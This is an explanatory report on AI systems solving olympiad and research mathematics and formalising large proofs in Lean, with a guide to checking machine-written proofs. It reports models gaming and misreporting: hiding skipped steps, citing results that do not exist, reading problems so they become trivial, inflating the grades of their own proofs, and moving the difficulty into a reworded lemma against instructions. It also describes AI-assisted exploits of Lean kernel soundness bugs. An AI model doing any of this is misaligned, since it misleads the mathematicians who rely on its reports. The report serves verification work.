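Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote proofs in prose that scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, just enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) state in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model worked from the official problem texts within the 4.5-hour limit, and that IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the criteria used for students. The developers had also given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The organisers confirmed the answers but did not examine the system that produced them.

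OpenAI did not enter the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but tested its own model on the problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the conditions quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Former Olympiad medallists reviewed the proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. Five students earned perfect scores, beating both companies' systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the contest had five easy-to-medium problems and one hard one, and that the systems solved all but the hard one.

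That last gap closed within a year. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) each announced a score of 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. After the students had sat the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human intervention. The organisers graded the solutions, and 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Huawei's score.

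Both entries added tools to a language model. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei used an agent built for the contest that could call tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing. Xiaohongshu put a branch of its model inside an internal system that generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) warns against crediting that score to the model the company later published.

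Unofficial tests suggest general models no longer needed such special preparation. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got full marks. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models with blind grading, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than gold required, for 12 cents. Cline sells a coding agent and used it to run the test, so the official grades are better evidence. Even so, school olympiads are clearly no longer hard for the best models.

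### What goes wrong, and how often

*QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for research problems, reports that models skip the hardest parts of a proof while still working on the easy ones. The resulting prose can hide the gap, with pages of sound algebra surrounding one sentence that asserts the crucial step without proving it. The system therefore requires its prover to mark the key original steps, and its verifier enforces this rule.

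Models also get citations wrong. When asked about a property of a knot, a Gemini model without web access based its proof on a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist. Feng and colleagues found that training in web search greatly reduced such inventions, but subtler errors appeared. In one answer, the model attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Such errors are harder to catch because a reader has to open the paper, not just look up its title.

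Models also tend to read an ambiguous question in whatever way makes it easiest to answer. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only under a reading Erdős did not intend, often one that made the problem trivial. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question he intended, and some of those repeated solutions already in the literature.

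False statements are particularly dangerous for prose systems because any supposed proof of one contains an error. The longer a system searches for a proof, the more chances it has to find one whose error its verifier will miss. Lean provers such as AlphaProof also try to disprove statements, and a prose system can do the same if it is prompted to "prove or disprove" them.

Rates of correct answers differ enormously between sets of problems:

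| System and problems | Proofs the verifier accepted | Correct, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, olympiad level | 29 of 30 problems | 96% |
| Aletheia, doctoral exercises | Under 60% of problems | Over 82% |
| Aletheia with an older model, open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 problems | 31.5% of 200, or 6.5% as intended |
| QED with GPT-5.5, research problems | 17 of 214 proofs | 17 of 17 |

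Part of the fall from 96% to 31.5% is due to the weaker model used in the Erdős test, which Feng and colleagues call substantially worse than its January 2026 successor. But even an equally good verifier would be right less often about the proofs it accepts on harder problems, because fewer of the proofs it reads are correct. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 70% of the proofs it reads are correct, about 95% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 5% are correct, about 32% of those it accepts will be. A high success rate on contest problems is therefore a bad guide to how far to trust the same system on an open problem.

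QED's verifier did much better, with no wrong proof among the 17 it accepted. But that sample is small, and a verifier whose acceptances were wrong one time in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of making no errors in 17.

### Model graders and human graders

On contest problems, marks from model graders now closely match those from people. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* describes a test on the US olympiad in which several models marked each proof. If their marks were within two points of each other, the lowest counted; otherwise, people decided. When people checked the results, they changed the marks of only three solutions, by at most two points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 inflated the marks for their own proofs. This bias is a reason to be cautious about a result from Shao and colleagues, who used their own verifier to show that DeepSeekMath-V2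 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on in-house problems.

Human graders are not a perfect standard either. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that clean, expected solutions are quick to mark, but that when a proof is messy or missing a step, graders must judge how much the gap matters. Experts split five to two over one of Aletheia's answers to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems.

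### Prose, Lean or both

Prose proofs are shorter than Lean proofs. A prose proof that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even only has to say that one of them is even, while a Lean proof needs several lines. Mathematicians can learn from a prose proof without knowing Lean, and its author can use any concept in the literature, even if Mathlib doesn't contain it. Feng and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that formal systems couldn't yet even state the questions of interest on most research frontiers. That gap has narrowed, but it still matters in fields where someone would first have to formalise years of recent definitions.

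The main argument for Lean is that its kernel checks proofs mechanically, so a wrong proof cannot pass by sounding convincing. When a language model judges proofs instead, each additional attempt at a hard problem is another chance for it to accept a wrong one. This matters more as proofs get longer, because later steps build on earlier ones. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an agent called Danus, in which many workers share a growing collection of established facts. A language model reviews each new fact, so one wrong acceptance can mislead every worker that relies on it.

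Many systems now find an argument in prose and check it in Lean. Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 already worked from informal proofs. *Turing Agent* and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) bring formal checking to agents for research mathematics. Formal checking can expose a hidden gap or a misquoted theorem, because the missing step and the theorem as quoted must both be proved in Lean. It can't repair a misread question, however, and Lean would have accepted faithful translations of the 50 Erdős answers that misread the question, because they were valid proofs.

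## How AI agents search for and assemble long formal proofs

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and the longest formal proofs run to millions of lines. Developers therefore divide such a proof into lemmas and assign them to many agents, each a model that works in a loop with Lean. An agent can build on another agent's lemma without rereading the proof, because Lean has already checked it.

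### A plan made of lemmas

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for this kind of work and illustrates it with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Huang showed that if you choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. In four dimensions, for example, any 9 of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbours among the 9.

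Huang's proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner, in which entries of 1 and −1 mark the edges of the cube. In four dimensions, eight of its eigenvalues are 2 and the other eight are −2. The rows and columns of the 9 chosen corners form a smaller matrix. A theorem of Cauchy's shows that the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is at least the eighth largest of the original, which is 2. Some chosen corner must have at least as many chosen neighbours as this largest eigenvalue, so it has at least two.

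The plan for the formal proof has the same parts:

```
Huang's theorem
├── the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours
├── Cauchy's theorem on the eigenvalues of a smaller matrix
├── half the eigenvalues of the cube's matrix are √n, half are −√n
└── the nonzero entries of that matrix mark the cube's edges
```

An agent writes a short Lean proof that derives the theorem from these four lemmas. The lemmas need not be proved yet, and the theorem counts as proved once all four are. Agents can split each lemma in the same way, so the plan grows into a large graph with many lemmas to work on in parallel.

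When several agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders of one shared file, their edits interfere with each other, and Lean has to recompile everything that depends on a changed part. Prove2Me instead stores each statement separately from its proofs and never changes a published statement. An agent can then prove one lemma without compiling the theorem that needs it. Proved lemmas go into a shared library with descriptions in ordinary language, and agents search this library before they write anything new.

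Agents working separately may also formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways. To prevent this, a person approves the main theorem, its definitions and a list of milestone lemmas before the work starts. The agents can add any other lemmas, and nobody has to read them, because a badly chosen lemma can waste effort but can't make the main theorem false.

Agents revise their plans when a lemma turns out to be false. While formalising Huang's theorem, one agent built part of its proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a boundary condition missing from the lemma, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

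The same approach works for single research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, including a solution that Aletheia had found in prose. That solution became 111 lemmas and theorems in 8,513 lines of Lean. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours, though it differs from the LeanMarathon system in more than its planning.

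### AlphaProof Nexus

Agents formalising a known proof can take their plan from the published text, but on an open problem nobody knows which lemmas are true or which would help. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof Nexus for such problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a basic and a full version.

The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that don't communicate. Each starts with a Lean file containing the target theorem and a `sorry`, edits the file, reads Lean's errors and edits again. If a session ends without a proof, the model records its findings in a comment in the file, and the next session continues from there. All copies stop once one finds a proof.

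The full agent has two additions. It can send any open goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It also keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs, so that one copy can continue another's work. Lean's verdict gives no measure of how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them seven at a time, and the system turns the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It then chooses which proof to work on next with a formula similar to the one in Aristotle's search:

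```
score = q + 0.2 × √N / (v + 1)
```

Here *q* is the proof's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *v* is how often the system has already chosen it, and *N* is the total number of choices among the 64 best-rated proofs. Suppose *N* is 100. A proof with a rating of 0.9 that the system has chosen 9 times scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A new proof with a rating of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the system chooses it over the first. If the system chose the new proof nine times and its rating didn't improve, its score would fall to about 0.7.

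Erdős problem 125 shows how the parts work together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether the share of whole numbers up to *N* that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as *N* grows. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the model guessed that it doesn't and wrote a plan for the proof. AlphaProof proved everything except the main lemma. The model then split that lemma into smaller steps, first finding powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal and then bounding the gaps between sums at those scales. AlphaProof proved the new lemmas within three minutes, which completed the proof.

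The full agent attempted 353 open Erdős problems that already had formal statements, spending up to 3,000 sessions on each. It solved nine, including two questions from 1970. It also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly formalised and new.

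These success rates, 2.5% and 9%, are low, but experts spent little time on the failed attempts. Lean rejected the bad proofs, so experts only had to check that the formal statements of the apparent successes matched the original problems. With Aletheia's prose answers, mathematicians had to find the flaws themselves.

That check still mattered, because the agent first solved problem 125 with "density" read in a way that made the question easier, and had to solve it again after people corrected the statement. It also solved a question by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it works.

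Mathematicians also used the agent in their own research. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems, one of them about 15 years old. In optimisation, researchers let the agent choose an algorithm's learning schedule. It found one and proved that the algorithm's error after *t* steps is at most proportional to 1/*t*, a better guarantee than the earlier one.

### What the extra machinery bought

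After the main experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved, and the basic agent solved all nine.

The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on problems 125 and 138, two of the harder ones, but about half as cost-efficient on the other problems for which the paper plots costs. Giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof, but not to the shared database, made it more efficient on two problems and hardly changed its efficiency on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine problems. A strong general model that could read Lean's errors therefore seems to have mattered most.

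The comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved. Nobody ran the basic agent on the rest of the 353, so it might have solved some that the full agent missed. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned the experiment, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so the team chose the full agent. Models have improved since, and the team expects the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

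The cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem excludes the searches on the 344 problems that the agent failed to solve. Those searches were part of the cost of finding the nine solutions, because nobody knew in advance which problems the agent could solve.

The agent's failures resemble those of systems that write proofs in prose. It often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that slightly reworded the target, even when its instructions forbade this. It also left lemmas unproved, claiming they were known results, and some of those results did not exist. Either move could pass for a finished proof in prose, but in Lean the unproved lemma is still marked with `sorry`.

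### Sphere packing, Fermat and the classification

AI systems have also helped formalise some famous proofs. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for proving in 2016 that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice packs spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. She and her collaborators soon proved a similar result in 24 dimensions. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), mathematicians used AI tools to formalise both proofs.

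People did much less of the work in formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof in 11 days in August 2026. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 argument. A solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to an unusual curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must be modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then implies that a particular kind of modular form would have to exist, but none does, so the equation has no solution.

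The agents' first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, whose graph of statements helped them decide what to prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a diary of the run, shows how often they had to judge how hard a proof would be. By the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another noticed that the lemma's proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which the plan estimated would take months, and found a shortcut that worked for Fermat's curve but not for the lemma as stated. Estimates could also be too long. On the fifth morning, the plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but the agents finished it that evening.

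The result has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many lines as Mathlib. People supplied the one-line statement of the goal, some encouragement and occasional instructions about priorities, but no mathematics. The agents started from human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two earlier projects. Anthropic says the work took about six billion output tokens (pieces of text generated by the model) but doesn't give the cost in dollars. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The theorem was already known, so the news was how quickly machines could formalise it.

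The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is larger still, at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification sorts the finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

By September 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University had used a system called FormaTheoria to formalise four important theorems on the way to the classification of finite simple groups. One was the Feit–Thompson theorem, which had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team produced 994,000 lines of code in about seven months. The plan for the last of the four theorems contained 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies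 was 458 steps. FormaTheoria records failed routes so that its agents don't repeat them. It ran independent tasks in parallel, which made the work 4.2 times as fast, but applied changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. A member of the team said the full classification was still a very long way off.

Axiom, an AI mathematics company, announced a formalization of the whole classification of finite simple groups the next month. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Staff engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The agents began with a plan of 108 milestones. They divided these into about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

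The formalisation departed from the published proof in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a claim in a 1986 proof fails for a particular group. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap.

| Project | Lines of code | Time | Cost | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | About 2.5 million | About nine years | – | Volunteers write and review it |
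| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 7 days | $100,000 | – |
| *Bandit Algorithms* textbook | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 | People approved the key statements |
| FormaTheoria's four theorems | 994,000 | About 7 months | – | People settled doubtful cases |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | One-line statement, occasional instructions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | – | Staff directed the agents |

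The two textbook costs aren't directly comparable. The $100,000 is an estimate at metered prices for a project with 30,000 agents, while the $400 is the price of two monthly consumer subscriptions shared by six agents. Chen and colleagues point out that the cheaper project used newer models, so the platform may explain only part of the difference.

### Why machine proofs are so long

The classification takes about 2,900 lines of Lean per published page. FormaTheoria's theorems take about 960, and the combinatorics textbook about 260. Some of this length is unavoidable, because a printed proof cites earlier results and leaves easy steps to the reader. If those results aren't in Mathlib, the agents have to formalise them too. Axiom's project drew on 715 papers and books.

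Much of the rest comes from the way agents work. Of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof, about 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. The proof also contains about 533,000 small lemmas, roughly 18 for every theorem, each local to the file that uses it. Mathlib contributors would try to replace many similar lemmas with one general theorem, and reviewers would insist on it. Agents have little reason to tidy their proofs if they only have to pass Lean's check, because Lean accepts a thousand-line proof as readily as a ten-line one.

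How generally a theorem is proved affects whether other projects can reuse it, as well as how long the proof is. The Fermat agents proved the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. That saved work, but a project that needs one of those theorems in full can't get it from this proof. Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

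Long proofs are also hard to compile. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Large teams of agents also have to queue to merge their work, because the project is recompiled after each change. Prove2Me avoids the queue, but it ties each result to one version of Lean and Mathlib and keeps these versions isolated from each other.

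Specialists disagree with AI enthusiasts about how fast to proceed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. As Alonso (2026) explains in a review, *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they would rather throw out poor AI-written code and redo it with AI's help than clean it up. They think a formal proof that nobody uses is worth little. Buzzard nevertheless told Anthropic that the Fermat proof shows AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on, since its upper layers rest on lower ones that AI also wrote. That is good evidence that agents can build on code from the same project, but having other people and projects build on it is a harder test.

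Tau Ceti, a library that extends Mathlib, is an attempt to design for reuse from the start. AIs write and review all its code, while people write the roadmaps and the review standards. Every roadmap has to connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti, and the project leaves recent research results to others. Axiom's proof of the classification is in the company's own repository, but the formal statement it proves is in Tau Ceti. To be sure what the statement means, people would have to check the definitions in about 5,600 of the over 250,000 lines that its file imports.

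Axiom has tried to build a reusable library of its own. Its *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents about 16 million lines of Lean covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, with each definition and theorem linked to the passage it formalises. Axiom released it in November 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to learn how easily they can build on it.

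## How a machine-written formal proof is checked

Nobody is going to read the 43.1 million lines of Lean that prove the classification of finite simple groups, and nobody needs to if someone makes a few other checks. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard listed these checks on his blog, Xena, as four questions to ask about any collection of Lean files, especially if AI wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

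People who write their own proofs can check them less strictly. The Lean manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof and could only go wrong by mistake. For such attempts, the blue double check mark that the editor puts beside a proved theorem is enough. An attempt is malicious if the code is designed to mislead its user or exploit a bug, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in this class. This caution makes sense because training rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts, and nobody has read the code.

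### Does the statement match?

A false statement compiles in Lean as easily as a true one, because the statement and its proof are separate. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem much like this one:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : Nat, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`Prop` marks a statement, which may be true or false. This one reads: for all natural numbers *n*, *a*, *b* and *c*, if *n* is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. One line of Lean proves that it is:

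```lean
example : ¬ Fermat := fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (by decide) (by decide)
```

The two uses of `decide` confirm that 2 < 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To repair the statement, its author has to require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

This mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the theorem. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the condition on *n* were 2 < n and n < 3. No whole number satisfies both, so the theorem would be true because it applies to no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

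A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such errors by reading the statement. This is harder when the statement uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Many of the 5,600 lines that matter for the classification of finite simple groups define the 26 exceptional groups.

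Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those 26 definitions carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because if one definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it could still be proved with an extra entry that doesn't belong there.

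In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems, and a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about one time in eight.

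Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been through all four checks, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

Small projects have the same trouble. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved, and the site has since corrected them.

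Even a perfect match between statements doesn't show that the prose proof accompanying the code is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the prose proof. A model that translates an argument into Lean can silently replace a faulty step with a sound one, and Lean will accept the result. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to learn the argument from the prose proof still has to check that proof.

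Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In their classification, the task is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. This worst-case result rules out a program that audits every possible statement correctly, but a specialist can still read one statement and see what it means.

### Does the code compile?

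The second check is to run Lean on all the files and see whether it reports an error. Anyone with a large enough computer can do this, but a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, so an AI-written file could in theory delete everything on the reader's machine. Buzzard therefore ran Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. When his computer ran out of memory, he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine, and the proof compiled on it.

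A failure here is usually obvious, because Lean prints an error or crashes, but it doesn't always mean the proof is wrong. Lean and its libraries change often, and two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release. Anyone who publishes a formal proof should record which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs.

A report from Lean that a proof succeeded can also be misleading. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a few lines of nonsense with Lean's blue check marks beside them. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in Lean's routines for handling text rather than in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0.

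### Which axioms does the proof use?

The third check is one command, `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Three are standard, and mathematicians use them constantly, mostly without noticing. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying which one.

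A fourth name on the list needs an explanation. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* points out that Lean stores `sorry` as an axiom, so if the name is `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. A model might also declare the hardest lemma to be an axiom and prove everything else. The file would compile, and only this list would show that the hard part was assumed. Some extra axioms are less suspicious, such as `Lean.trustCompiler`, which in Lean versions up to 4.28.0 meant that the proof relied on the result of a compiled program, so the compiler had to be trusted too.

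The list of axioms can change even when the proof doesn't. Under the newest Lean release, the lists for eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems included `Classical.choice`, which their pages had left out, because Lean's developers had replaced a small fact in the library with one whose proof uses choice. This did no harm, since nearly everyone accepts all three standard axioms, but it would have mattered to someone who had advertised a proof without choice.

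### Comparator

A malicious proof could tamper with both the check marks and the list of axioms, because they come from the same running copy of Lean that has just executed the proof's code. The Lean manual therefore recommends a tool called Comparator for any proof that may be malicious.

Comparator starts from a challenge file, which should come from somebody other than the solver. It contains the statement and a `sorry`. For Fermat's Last Theorem it could be:

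```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The solver supplies a second file, which has to contain a theorem with the same name and a complete proof. A short settings file, described on Lean's page for the tool, names the theorem and the permitted axioms, normally the standard three. Comparator then works through these steps:

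1. It compiles the solution in a sandbox.
2. It exports the finished proof as plain data, with no programs left in it to run.
3. It confirms that the exported theorem is the one in the challenge, including the definitions it uses.
4. It confirms that the proof depends only on the permitted axioms.
5. It rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel in a separate process and, if the user asks, with a second kernel.

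A challenge can leave a definition blank as well as a proof. In de Moura's example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the solver has to supply a number and prove that it is greater than 37, and it supplies 38. This is useful for problems that ask for an answer. But if the challenge asks for the largest number with some property, the solver may define its answer as "the largest number with that property", which is correct but useless because it doesn't identify the number.

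Comparator handles the second and third of Buzzard's questions. It also makes the first much less work, because a person has to read only the challenge and the definitions it relies on, not the solution. But it can't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. OpenAI's Lean code for Lech's conjecture is a Comparator challenge, and the statement to be proved is Corollary 5.4.

### Does a second kernel agree?

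The fourth check is to export the proof and run it through a kernel that somebody else wrote, in the hope that it doesn't share a fault with Lean's official C++ kernel. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, had 36 checkers by December 2026, according to Breitner.

The Arena runs each checker on proofs it should accept and proofs it should reject. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a new checker written from scratch in Rust gave no wrong verdicts and checked Mathlib in about 37 minutes. It gave no verdict in a few cases, including a large Navier–Stokes proof.

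Until recently, this sort of rechecking took some setup. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced `lake check`, a single command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels, and a version of the official one that stops when its memory is corrupted instead of giving a wrong answer. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug or a limitation.

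External kernels still can't check the largest projects. They have to process a whole project at once, and de Moura says this approach doesn't scale to the sizes that people now produce. One project has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are writing proposals for libraries of over a billion. So the fourth question is hardest to answer for the proofs that no person could read.

Some people doubt that second kernels are worth the trouble. Isabelle and its relatives don't need to store finished proofs, because only a small set of trusted rules can create anything of type "theorem". Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's stored proofs use a great deal of memory and that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He wrote this on July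 30, 2026, and that week's news seemed to support his view.

### The soundness bugs of summer 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of it, made with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof.

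The disproof exploited a soundness bug in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain type definitions, so a carefully built definition could be used to prove `False`, from which every statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

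Nanoda, the second kernel, did make the check that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs at once. The old version of nanoda accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Bailey's project had fixed that bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4lean copies the official kernel's handling of such definitions, so it had the same bug as the official kernel and could not check them independently.

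Lean had other soundness bugs that summer, both before and after this one. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) describe one from the week before, which worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator's separate process stopped it. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the Collatz bug got past Comparator unless the user had turned on a second kernel. OpenAI then lent Lean's developers an AI system specialised in security, and a second postmortem followed on August 24. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) list three more ways to prove `False`, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with internal models.

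| Fixed in | What went wrong | Found with | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (July 22) | Missing safeguard in the kernel | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2 (July 28) | Missing check on some type definitions | AI assistance | Comparator alone was not safe; current nanoda was |
| 4.34.0 (September 14) | An answer could depend on which questions came before | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda caught it |
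| 4.34.0 | Kernel skipped a rule instead of rejecting bad input | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda missed it; lean4lean probably didn't have it |
| 4.34.0 | Memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs | OpenAI's internal models | Kernels that don't use that software were safe |

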